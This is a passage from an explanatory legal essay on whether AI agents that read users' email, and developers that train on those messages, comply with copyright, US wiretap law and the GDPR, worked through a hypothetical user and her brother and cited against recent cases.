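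The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on copies that people make while browsing. In *Meltwater* (C-360/13, 2014), newspaper publishers argued that customers of Meltwater, a media monitoring service, needed a licence just to read its reports online, because their computers made copies on the screen and in the browser's cache. The court held that readers don't need the owner's permission to make these copies, because they are temporary and a necessary part of viewing a web page.

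This supports Ana's right to read the article and may support some of the short-lived copies her agent makes when reading it for her. It doesn't support training on the article. The browser's copies exist only because someone is viewing a page, and the software replaces them in the ordinary course of browsing, whereas a developer makes a training copy on purpose, after the viewing is over.

Many European countries also let people copy works for private use. In 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that this can include copies saved in rented cloud storage, so Ana's copy doesn't have to be on her own laptop. But the developer can't rely on this exception for training, because it covers only individuals copying for private, non-commercial purposes.

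A company that copies works for its customers can't always rely on their right to make private copies. VCAST let people in Italy choose television programmes, which it then picked up from the broadcast signal and recorded for them in the cloud. In *VCAST* (C-265/16, 2017), the Court of Justice held that the customers' right didn't cover this service, because VCAST was also supplying the programmes. It needed the owners' permission for that, even though the broadcasts were free to watch in Italy.

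Cablevision won in New York with a broadly similar recorder, although it was licensed to carry the channels it recorded. VCAST isn't an exact comparison for Ana's agent, because VCAST captured the broadcasts itself, while the newspaper sends Ana the article in response to her own login. Still, the VCAST case shows that a European company can't assume a customer's rights cover everything it does at her request, let alone a training copy she never requested.

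### Song lyrics in Munich, dolphins in Hungary

The mining exception may also not apply if the model contains the work. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies a developer makes to prepare its training data, but held that it doesn't cover memorised lyrics, because a model that can reproduce a song contains the song itself as well as information about it.

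The court held OpenAI responsible for the output, rejecting its argument that users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. It also found that the songwriters had not silently agreed to training, because this wasn't a use they should have expected. A developer that relies on correspondents' silence would face the same problem, and Ana's brother has even less reason than a professional songwriter to expect his words to be used for training.

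The ruling was open to appeal, and a London judge had taken a different view under British law a week earlier. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, she held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures it was trained on. The Munich reasoning is also most useful for famous texts. Popular lyrics appear on thousands of web pages, and models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Usually, no one could extract a passage of a single email from a model, so a dispute over the email would again depend on whether the developer had lawful access to it.

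In *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), still pending in October 2026, a publisher sued after a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise one of its articles. The Hungarian court hearing the case has asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying in the legal sense and, if so, whether Article 4 covers it. It has also asked whether the chatbot's provider is responsible when a user's request points to a particular article. An answer to that last question would help to establish how far users are responsible for what their agents do. But the facts don't involve a subscriber's copy, so the Court of Justice could decide the case without settling whose access must be lawful.

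### What people think authors are owed

A developer may be legally free to train on an article and still have a duty to ask its author for permission. Many people seem to believe developers have this duty. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour, compared with 90% and 4% of the public.

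The exact percentages are not very reliable. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap surveys, and most respondents lived in Europe. People who feel strongly about AI may also have been more likely to answer. But only a very skewed sample would show 90% opposition if the public were evenly divided. More than half of the public respondents used chatbots, so most had some experience with the technology.

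Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may be more permissive because they know how slow and expensive licensing is, or because unlicensed training helps their careers. The question was about the copyright holder's consent, so the answers don't show what people would think if a subscriber had agreed in the holder's place. Someone who objects to training on a public page without its author's consent would probably object at least as much if the page were behind a paywall, but respondents weren't asked about that.

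These opinions are not directly relevant to the four factors or Article 4. They matter more to lawmakers, and to developers deciding how far to use whatever freedom the law gives them. The main moral reply is that asking everyone is impossible. President Trump made this argument in 2025, when he compared training to reading and said that paying for every article is "not doable". This is a fair point about web pages whose authors can't be traced, but a poor excuse for not asking a newspaper, which is easy to contact and may already sell licences to other developers.

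## Whose consent counts when an agent reads private messages in the United States?

American wiretap law comes closer than copyright to addressing the brother's real complaint, which is that a company has his diagnosis. It also covers conversations in which only one person has agreed to let an outsider listen, though lawmakers disagree on whether that person's consent is enough.

### One person's consent or everyone's

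The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting private communications, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA) extended it to email. The Act generally permits an interception if one party to the communication consents. Most states take the same approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026). The reasoning is similar to the idea of assumed risk in *Matlock*.

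California and some other states, including Florida and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent. California's rule is in the 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). Ana's agreement may be enough for her brother's words as well as her own under the federal rule, but not under California's. She also can't safely assume that her own state's law applies, because in 2006 California's highest court applied the state's rule to calls that a brokerage had recorded in Georgia.

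Under federal law, a party's consent doesn't count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort.

The brother wouldn't have to prove a financial loss under either law. O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* puts the damages at $5,000 per violation under CIPA, and at the greater of $10,000 per violation or $100 a day under ECPA. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (2024) describes a class action over a company's use of AI software in which the plaintiffs alleged no actual damages but sought at least $1 billion, because the class had hundreds of thousands of members.

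### Messages on their way and messages in storage

Consent matters only if there has been an interception, and reading the brother's email may not count as one. The Wiretap Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and courts have generally taken this to mean acquiring them during transmission.

In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), a pilot ran a private website that criticised his employer. The site's terms barred managers, but a vice-president got in by using the names of two other pilots, with their permission. The Ninth Circuit held that he hadn't intercepted anything, because the pages were in storage on a server when he read them.

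The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, but it lets the user of a service authorise access to messages intended for her. The pilot's claim under that act survived because the two colleagues might never have used the site. Ana does use her inbox, so she can let her agent open an email her brother sent her.

California's main wiretap provision, section 631 of CIPA, has a similar limit. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it prohibits outsiders from reading communications "in transit" without consent. An email that has been in Ana's inbox for a month isn't in transit in any ordinary sense, but the answer is less clear for one that software processes the moment it arrives. Cases still depend on this point. Law360's *Laser Hair Removal Co. Can't Shave Google Tracking Suit* reports a November 2026 ruling that let a customer's claim go ahead because she had plausibly alleged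 that communications were read in transit.

### People who wrote to Gmail users

A mail provider handles each message before the recipient can open it. People who sued Google from 2010 onwards alleged that it scanned Gmail at that stage to target advertising, and that it built profiles of its users. Judge Lucy Koh, in the federal trial court for northern California, eventually took charge of seven of these suits.

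Some of the plaintiffs in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013) had no Gmail account and had only exchanged messages with people who did. Judge Koh noted that none of Google's express agreements applied to them. Google argued that its own users had agreed to email scanning by accepting its terms, and that everyone who sends email, with or without a Gmail account, understands that such processing is part of email. Koh refused to dismiss the wiretap claims on either ground.

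Her answer on Gmail users matters even where one person's consent is enough. If Google's disclosures were too unclear for its own users to have agreed, nobody had consented, and the one-party rule did not protect Google. A developer that relies on a default setting could have the same problem with Ana.

In March 2014 Koh declined to certify the proposed classes, so the non-users could not sue as a group. She found that whether a person had consented by implication was an "intensely factual question", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn't Coincidental, Grandma*. Someone who kept writing to Gmail users after reading a news article about the scanning might have consented, but someone who had never heard of it had not, so the court would have had to examine people one at a time. The Ninth Circuit declined to review the decision, and by July the remaining plaintiffs had dropped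 their claims.

This reasoning becomes less favorable to people like Ana's brother as AI agents become better known. If he read the Associated Press report about agents and inboxes and then emailed Ana anyway, a developer could argue that he had accepted the risk. He could answer that knowing an agent may read his email is different from knowing a company may train on it.

Daniel Matera, who had never had a Gmail account, brought another case in 2015 on behalf of other non-users. The classes he proposed in *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016) show how much the choice of law matters. His California class had no end date, but his federal class stopped at 19 December 2014, the date of a Google privacy policy. He probably feared that the new policy had secured Gmail users' consent. Their consent would have ended the federal claim for everyone who wrote to them afterwards, without affecting the California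 claim.

Google relied on an exception for equipment that a communications provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Koh had already limited this exception to interceptions that help transmit a message or are incidental to transmitting it. In August 2016 she again refused to dismiss the case.

*Matera* ended in a settlement. The first version would have stopped Google from scanning messages for advertising before they reached the mailbox, but not after. Koh rejected it in March 2017, partly because the proposed notice didn't explain the scanning clearly enough. That June Google said it would stop using the contents of consumers' Gmail to personalise ads, and in 2018 Koh approved a revised settlement that paid the non-users no damages. The lawsuits may well have influenced Google, but they produced no final ruling on whether the scanning was illegal.

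### When is a company only the user's tool?

Ana can't consent for her brother under California's rule, so the developer needs a different argument. A party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, and courts have accepted that a tape recorder that party uses isn't an eavesdropper either. The developer can argue that its agent, like a tape recorder, is a tool Ana uses and not a separate eavesdropper.

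Courts have tested this argument in two ways. Some ask what the company does with the data. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), visitors to a diet company's website complained that a software firm, FullStory, had recorded what they did there. A federal judge in California treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, because it stored the data for Noom to analyse and the visitors hadn't alleged that it used the data for itself.

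Other courts ask what the company is able to do. *Ambriz v. Google*, decided in February 2025, concerned an AI service that Google sold to call centres. Google said it didn't train on the calls unless its business customers consented, and that the complaint didn't allege it had trained on them. According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, the court held that the alleged "capability" to improve Google's models with the calls was enough.

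In August 2025 the same court took this approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* Eliza Taylor had phoned a Domino's in California to order a pizza and thought she was speaking to an employee. She alleged that an AI assistant run by ConverseNow had taken the call, recorded her name, address and card details, and used such data to improve itself. The judge let her claims proceed and rejected as "flippant" the argument that nobody expects privacy when ordering a pizza.

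Training counts against a developer under both tests. The tests give different answers only when the developer could train on a message but doesn't, as applying them to Ana's agent shows:

| How the developer treats messages | What it does (*Noom*) | What it can do (*Ambriz*) |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on them | Outsider | Outsider |
| It would train only if Ana agreed, and she hasn't | Ana's tool | Probably an outsider |
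| It has no means of using them for itself | Ana's tool | Ana's tool |

OpenAI's business accounts probably belong in the second row, because the company doesn't train on their content by default. Google was in much the same position in *Ambriz*. So a correspondent in California could bring a claim against a developer that obtained the message in transit, even if the developer kept its promise not to train on it.

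The second test seems too harsh, because almost any company that holds text on its own servers could train on it, so very few could qualify as tools. Its defenders can reply that people whose words are recorded can't see what the company later does with them, so the first test would make their rights depend on facts they can't check. Trial courts remain divided. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a San Diego court adopted the second test in November 2025 but also found that the complaint alleged actual use (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

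Evidence against the companies often comes from their own public statements. The judge in Taylor's case cited ConverseNow's claim that its system learned from "millions of live conversations each month". *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a later suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. That suit also quotes the company's privacy policy against it. A developer that tells users it trains on their conversations will struggle to argue in court that it only records them.

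### Otter and the people without accounts

Otter.ai sells an assistant that takes notes in online meetings. Like Ana, its customers choose the tool and agree to its terms, while it records what other people say. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, was on a call that another participant's assistant recorded. He sued in August 2025 (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*), and the court later combined his suit with three others.

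According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the assistant automatically joins meetings on Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, records and transcribes them, takes screenshots, and makes voiceprints that identify speakers across meetings. They also allege that Otter sends all this to its servers and trains its models on the recordings and transcripts, without telling the other participants or getting their consent.

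In its privacy policy, Otter made its customers responsible for getting consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", and in its terms it told them to make sure they had "the necessary permissions". OpenAI's warranty about users' input works similarly. The plaintiffs object that Otter put the instruction in a policy that few participants would read.

Otter argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or host. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument as a reason to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that Otter was a separate eavesdropper, because the complaint alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including machine learning (Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026)).

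The main CIPA claim therefore survived for all the California plaintiffs, as did claims under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. Lee dismissed the computer-access claims because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged the kind of loss those laws require. She let only one plaintiff, who had described a call with a medical provider, continue with a claim for invasion of privacy. The others had called their conversations "sensitive", which wasn't enough. She allowed the plaintiffs to amend most of the dismissed claims with more detail.

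The survival of the federal wiretap claim is more surprising, because the account holders had consented. The plaintiffs relied on the exception for crimes and torts. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, they argued that Otter captured the conversations to train its systems for profit, and that this amounted to the torts of intrusion upon seclusion and conversion (treating someone else's property as your own). Lee found the theory plausible.

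If this theory succeeds, it could defeat one-party consent wherever a company intercepts communications to train on them. But the plaintiffs have to show that training on someone's words without permission is itself a tort, and no court decided that in August. Lee had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, so a judge or jury could still find that Otter did not eavesdrop. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that the court held Otter to be an eavesdropper.

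### Granola's likely defence and RingCentral's successful one

Granola's notetaker captures sound through the user's computer rather than joining the meeting as a visible participant. The company advertises that "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Its notices to other participants are off unless the customer turns them on. A Florida woman who had never used Granola sued the company on 30 July 2026.

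She alleges that Granola uses anonymised data from meetings to improve its models, by default on some plans. A customer can turn this off, but Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without accounts cannot. Matera had sued on behalf of people without Gmail accounts eleven years earlier. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026), in *The Wave Continues to Build*, call suing on behalf of non-users a novel theory, which is perhaps true for AI notetakers.

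The law firm Barnes & Thornburg assessed the complaint against Granola the day before the Otter ruling, when Granola hadn't yet answered it. In *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), the firm expects one-party consent to be the main obstacle to the federal claim, because the Granola user agreed. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception to one-party consent for crimes and torts as requiring a purpose beyond the interception itself, and the firm thinks the torts in this complaint are essentially the recording. If the federal claim failed, a plaintiff from Florida would have trouble leading a nationwide class under California law.

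Lee's ruling weakens this defence but doesn't remove it. Training happens after the recording and serves a different purpose, so it might be the further purpose that the Ninth Circuit requires. Granola could reply that using anonymised data to improve a product harms nobody. It also says it doesn't save audio, but that may help less than it seems to, because CIPA prohibits learning the contents of a communication, which a live transcript allows.

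A company has already won a federal case on different grounds. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a caller complained that RingCentral's phone service had transcribed, summarised and analysed calls to dental clinics without callers' knowledge. A federal court in Illinois accepted that secret listening was a real injury, but dismissed the case on 13 January 2026 under the ordinary-course exception, leaving the plaintiff free to file again. The judge found that the exception applied even when read narrowly, because the listening was essential to the "AI-powered business communications platform" that RingCentral sold. The plaintiff had brought no claim under state law.

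*Lisota* helps a company that both carries messages and analyses them for its customers, but it gives less support to training on those messages. The court distinguished earlier cases in which companies had used what they intercepted to target advertising, a separate business aim. Training future models looks more like advertising, since Ana's phone call or email would reach her just as well without it. A developer whose agent only accesses her inbox would also have to explain why it counts as a provider of the communication service.

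### The same news by email and by phone

When Ana's agent opens an email that arrived last month, the developer probably hasn't intercepted anything, and Ana can authorise access to her own mail. Her consent is very likely enough for the agent to read it, even if her brother lives in California.

These laws mostly don't settle whether the developer may train on the email. They regulate how someone obtains a message and restrict the use of illegally intercepted messages, but the developer obtained this one lawfully. That doesn't mean Ana has authorised the training on her brother's behalf, but he would need a different legal basis for a claim. He might sue for invasion of privacy, and he could describe the email's contents much more specifically than most of the Otter plaintiffs described theirs. But the developer would point out that he sent the email to Ana freely.

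Ana's brother would also need to show that the agent had read his email. In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. Wen, writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, reports that a California federal court dismissed the case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs didn't identify any personal data that Gemini had accessed. The judge also refused to consider an injunction because the plaintiffs could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint. Identifying the data would be a serious problem for Ana's brother, who would have to ask her what her agent had opened. The judge's reason for refusing to consider an injunction wouldn't apply to him, because the setting is in Ana's account.

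His position would improve if the agent were part of the mail service and processed messages before delivering them. The Gmail rulings would then be relevant. Ana's informed consent would normally satisfy federal law, but under California's rule the company would also need his consent unless it could persuade a court that it was only her tool. That would be hard to prove if the company trained on the messages.

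If he phones Ana instead and her agent takes notes, the case looks like Otter's. The agent captures his words as he speaks them, so there is no dispute about storage. Section 632 of CIPA also prohibits anyone, including a participant, from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, so Ana herself could be liable if the call is confidential and her agent records it without that consent.

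But on a call, Ana can ask him. She could say that her assistant takes notes and that the company may train on them, and he could refuse before mentioning his illness. He gets no such chance when an agent reads ten years of email. As a result, he has more protection for what he tells her on the phone than for the same news in an email, even though the email is already in a form that a developer can copy and keep.

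## What does European data protection law require for people who never opted in?

Suppose Ana and her brother both live in the European Union. It then matters much less whether he tells her about his illness by phone or by email. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly all automated handling of information about identifiable people. A developer therefore needs a legal ground to copy a ten-year-old email, just as it does to record a call.

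Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds for processing personal data, including consent, a contract and legitimate interests. If the developer relies on consent, it has to come from the data subject, the person the data describe. Article 4 defines consent as that person's agreement to the processing of data "relating to him or her". The diagnosis relates to Ana's brother, so she can't consent to its processing on his behalf. As in ethics, the exceptions for parents and guardians don't cover the sister of a competent adult.

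One sentence can relate to two people, though. If the illness is hereditary, the email also contains information about Ana's own health. She can consent to its use as data about her, but her brother keeps his rights over it because it is also about him.

The developer may not even have Ana's consent. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the online lottery company Planet49, that a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A training switch that is on by default has the same defect. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that AI companies often base their training on legitimate interests instead, although the law on this has been disputed. If a developer does that, Ana's switch only lets her object, and leaving it on doesn't give the developer permission from her or anyone else.

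### The household exemption

Ana herself may not have to follow the GDPR. Article 2 exempts people who process personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". In two cases, the Court of Justice ruled on the scope of the same exemption in an earlier directive.

In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who taught in a Swedish parish, made web pages for people preparing for confirmation. She described 18 colleagues, gave some of their phone numbers, and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that the exemption for personal or household activities didn't cover her, because an indefinite number of people could read the pages. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data.

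František Ryneš put a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic after attackers had broken his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings helped to identify two suspects, one of whom complained about the filming. In *Ryneš* (2014), the court held that a camera pointed at a public space fell outside the exemption because filming there was not a "purely" personal or household activity. But it accepted that letters and address books are household matters even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives.

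Ana's inbox seems to count as correspondence. The Irish Data Protection Commission, in *What is the household exemption?*, adds that the data must have no connection with a professional or commercial activity and must not be made public. Asking an agent to explain a brother's email seems well within these limits. Agreeing to training is a less clear case, because Ana would be passing the email to a company for its commercial use. Still, she publishes nothing, and it would be harsh to treat her as a data business because she left a setting unchanged. Someone who sold recordings of family phone calls, as Neon's users could, would find it harder to claim the exemption.

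The household exemption doesn't protect the developer. Under the GDPR's preamble, the Regulation still applies to those who "provide the means" for household processing (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*). Training would fall outside the exemption even without this recital, because a company working on its own products isn't engaged in a personal or domestic activity.

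### Who answers for which step?

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that starts to decide the purposes itself counts as a controller for that processing. American courts have asked whether an agent is only the user's tool. Under the GDPR, the answer is fairly clear for training, because the developer chose that purpose and is therefore a controller.

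The user may share the responsibility if the household exemption doesn't apply to her. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook as soon as the page loaded, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. The Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, because it had added the button for its own commercial benefit, but that it wasn't a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

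Ana could be in the shop's position if she works as a designer and her agent reads clients' emails. She would then need her own legal ground for sending those emails to the developer, and would have to tell the people concerned. Under the reasoning in *Fashion ID*, the developer would be responsible for the later training. But if Ana had deliberately turned the setting on, a regulator might ask whether she had helped decide on that purpose, because she would have done more than the shop did about Facebook's later uses.

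The exemption probably covers Ana's handling of the brother's email, which leaves only the developer responsible. That seems fair, since Ana couldn't answer most of the questions he might ask about the training.

### Contacts who never joined

The social network Twoo relied on its members' consent to use other people's data. It let members connect address books from services such as Gmail and WhatsApp and invite their contacts to join. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2020) reports that the Belgian Data Protection Authority, in its *Decision on the merits 25/2020* (2020), fined Twoo €50,000 because the company had no proper legal ground for handling the data of people who only appeared in members' address books.

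Twoo argued that its members had consented. In *Belgian DPA Sanctions Social Media Company for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, the law firm Hunton explains that the authority held Twoo responsible, as controller, for having a valid ground to process data about members' contacts. A member's consent did not provide that ground. The authority had worked with 23 other regulators in 16 EU countries, so the decision reflected more than one national regulator's view.

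The feature's design made the problem worse. Twoo ticked the recipients of the invitations in advance, according to a case summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators (EDPB, 2022). Twoo also kept contacts' details for three months after a member closed an account, unless the member had stopped the synchronisation.

*Tell a friend but only with your friend's consent*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the decision puts platforms in a "near-impossible situation". A platform can hardly ask strangers for permission to write to them without writing to them first. The objection has some force for invitations, which can't work without the friend's address, but much less for AI training, because Ana's agent can work without it.

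Regulators came closer to Ana's situation when they considered payment services. Suppose Ana connects a budgeting app to her bank account, and the account shows that her brother repaid her €40 "for the taxi to the clinic". He has no contract with the app and has never heard of it. The Board calls someone like him a "silent party". It first addressed the problem in a letter to the European Parliament. According to Iles, in *The EDPB Replies to Queries from European Parliament*, the question was whether processing can be legitimate when only someone else has consented.

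The Board answered more fully in its Guidelines 06/2020, under which the app can process the brother's data on the ground of legitimate interests in order to serve Ana. According to Timelex's *EDPB clarifies interplay between GDPR and PSD2*, balancing those interests against the silent party's may require safeguards such as taking as little of that person's data as possible, strictly limiting its purpose and encrypting it. The app can't use the data for any other purpose unless a law requires it.

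The Board also ruled out two ways around this limit. The app can't seek the brother's consent, because it would have to process his data to contact him and has no legal ground for doing that. Article 6(4) sometimes allows data to be reused for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one, but the app can't rely on this because the brother has no relationship with it, can't expect it to reuse his data and may not know that it exists.

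This is almost exactly the distinction between using data for the task and using it for training. The Guidelines aren't binding, however, and they rest partly on the EU's payment services directive, which restricts what these apps may do with data. Although a developer could object that no such directive governs AI agents, the Board's points about the missing relationship and the brother's expectations don't depend on banking law. An email about an illness is also usually more revealing than a taxi fare.

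### Legitimate interests in three steps

Most of the argument in Europe is therefore about legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested, applies this ground to AI models. The Board notes that the GDPR's legal grounds have no hierarchy, so a developer isn't doing something second-rate by choosing this one. It has to pass three tests:

1. It must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
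2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way of achieving it as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected must not outweigh the developer's interest.

Building a better assistant easily passes the first test, because it is a lawful aim and the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify. In that case, the Dutch tennis association had sold members' details to sponsors. The court doubted that the sale was necessary, since the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed.

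A developer can't ask the brother as easily. But necessity depends on what the developer needs, and OpenAI's Gmail rule suggests that a developer can manage without most private mail. A rival could answer that public text is running short and that a model learns things from real correspondence that it doesn't learn from web pages. The rival would then have to explain why emails from people who agreed wouldn't be enough.

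For the third test, the Board considers what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the developer, where the data came from and the setting in which they shared it. This resembles Nissenbaum's approach but gives more weight to the developer's safeguards. For example, removing names or waiting between collection and training so that people can object can help the developer pass this test.

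The brother wrote privately to a relative about his health. He has no account with the developer, and only Ana can use the safeguards in her settings. The balance would probably favour him even if the developer removed his name, because anonymity, as the Board defines it, depends on how likely it is that someone could still identify him. The developer has a reasonable case for processing a message that contains only "lunch at one?". A large mailbox holds both kinds of message, so a developer that relies on this ground for all of it has to justify processing the most sensitive messages it can expect to find.

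The Board warned that unlawful training can make the later use of a model unlawful too, unless the developer has made the model anonymous. This does not mean that one email will take a model off the market. Regulators can choose among remedies, and most of them would make sense only if regulators first showed that the model still contains personal data.

### Health data and Article 9

Passing the legitimate interests balancing test wouldn't be enough to make processing the brother's diagnosis lawful. Article 9 prohibits processing health and genetic data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The exceptions include cases where the brother gives explicit consent or has "manifestly" made the information public himself. Emailing his sister does neither, and a friend's online fundraiser doesn't count as the brother making it public.

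The category of sensitive data is wide. In Lindqvist, it included a mention of a colleague's injured foot. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that it also includes information from which someone can infer a sensitive fact, such as a spouse's name that reveals a person's sexual orientation. So deleting the name of the illness may not be enough under Article 9 either. The court has also said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition. An unsorted mailbox is an example of such a collection.

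Read literally, Article 9 is also a problem for the summary that Ana asked for, because the developer processes the diagnosis to produce it and the brother hasn't explicitly consented to that either. The developer can argue that it is only handling Ana's correspondence on her instructions, as a webmail provider does. Regulators have not been trying to stop people from receiving emails about their relatives' health, and a reading that did so would be absurd, but the text has no exception that neatly covers this processing. The argument from Ana's instructions also no longer applies once the developer keeps the email for its own use.

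### Telling him, and letting him refuse

Even a developer with a valid legal basis has to tell people what it is doing with their data. When a company gets someone's personal data from another source, Article 14 of the GDPR normally requires it to tell that person, within a month at the latest, who the company is, why it has the data, which legal basis it relies on, where the data came from and what rights the person has.

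The company can skip the individual notice if sending it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information. A developer would surely rely on this exception. Its argument is strong for the brother's doctor, who may appear only as "Dr Weber", and weaker for the brother, whose address is at the top of his email. But writing to him would look much like Twoo's invitations, and millions of such notices would be unwelcome. The likely result is a public notice, so the brother would have to read the privacy policy of a product he doesn't use to find the information.

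If he did, he could object under Article 21, which lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. A frightened patient who doesn't want his diagnosis in a training set has an obvious reason. He can also ask under Article 15 whether the developer holds data about him, which would help with the problem of proof he faces in American courts. He can complain to a regulator without showing he lost any money.

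These rights work badly for someone who doesn't know which companies have his data. If his 50 correspondents use agents from six developers, he would have to write to all six. Each developer would have to find the messages that concern him, including those in which Ana calls him only "my brother". It would also need to keep some record of his name to recognise them.

He also has to object quickly because, like Ana's opt-out, an objection doesn't undo earlier training. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, gave the same warning.

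### Public posts in Cologne

The leading court decision on legitimate interests as a basis for AI training concerned posts that anyone could read. In 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on what adult users in Europe had made public on Facebook and Instagram, including old posts, comments, photos and captions. The consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later.

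Its reasoning followed the three steps. In *Urgent decision*, the news site heise online reports that the judges accepted Meta's interest as legitimate and saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to pursue it. They had no doubt that training needs large amounts of data, which Meta couldn't reliably anonymise in full. Users had known about the plans since the previous year and could object or make their posts private. The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the decision convincing and in line with the Irish regulator's assessment and the Board's Opinion.

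People who only appear in the posts can do neither of those things. If a friend posts a photo of Ana's brother leaving hospital, only the friend can make it private. The law firm BDK Advokati reports in *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* that the court recognised this but thought the effect on such people was relatively slight, so Meta's interest still prevailed. It also reports that the judges gave weight to the EU's aim, stated in the AI Act, of leading the world in trustworthy AI. That is an odd reason to weigh against a particular patient's interests, because any developer could cite it for almost any data.

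The court considered that someone who posts about their own illness on a public profile has made that information public and loses the protection of Article 9 for it. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges thought that the prohibition on processing other people's sensitive data needs "activation", meaning it would apply only once the person concerned had asked Meta to remove the data from the post or the training set.

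The idea that a request activates Article 9's prohibition comes from a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. A search engine can't check every page on the web for sensitive facts in advance, so it has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. The comparison with AI training is weak because a developer can't remove a post from a model the way a search engine can stop showing a page for a particular search. Requiring a request also reverses Article 9, which prohibits the processing unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone asks. Under this approach, a person who never learns about the post never gets the protection. The Cologne judges were not entirely sure of this point.

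The decision is also limited because the judges were ruling on an urgent request, and the parties can still bring the dispute to full proceedings. Not every regulator agreed with Meta. Hamburg's data protection authority had been preparing urgent measures but dropped them after the ruling to keep the European position consistent.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the court's reasons important for any company that wants to train on customers' data. They would help a developer whose agent had read the friend's fundraiser. They would help much less with the email, because the court relied on the fact that an average user must realise anyone can see a public post and search engines can find it. If the intrusion was slight because the posts were public, it would not be slight for a private message.

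Meta's limit to adult users has the same gap as Google's rule for Gemini, because adults post pictures of children. Article 6 gives children's interests particular weight in the balance.

### What regulators have written about agents

None of these cases involved an AI agent. Regulators began to publish on agents in 2026, and the most detailed publication is the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) from Spain's regulator, the AEPD. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that the AEPD's guidance follows a similar analysis by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and connects GDPR duties with features of agents such as memory, planning and the ability to act.

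The Spanish authority wrote its guidance for organisations that decide to use agents in their own processing, such as a clinic that has an agent sort its mail. The guidance doesn't assess whether any particular use is lawful. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026), highlights the authority's warning that responsibility becomes harder to assign when an agent acts autonomously, and that organisations therefore have to work out who is controller and who is processor in each case.

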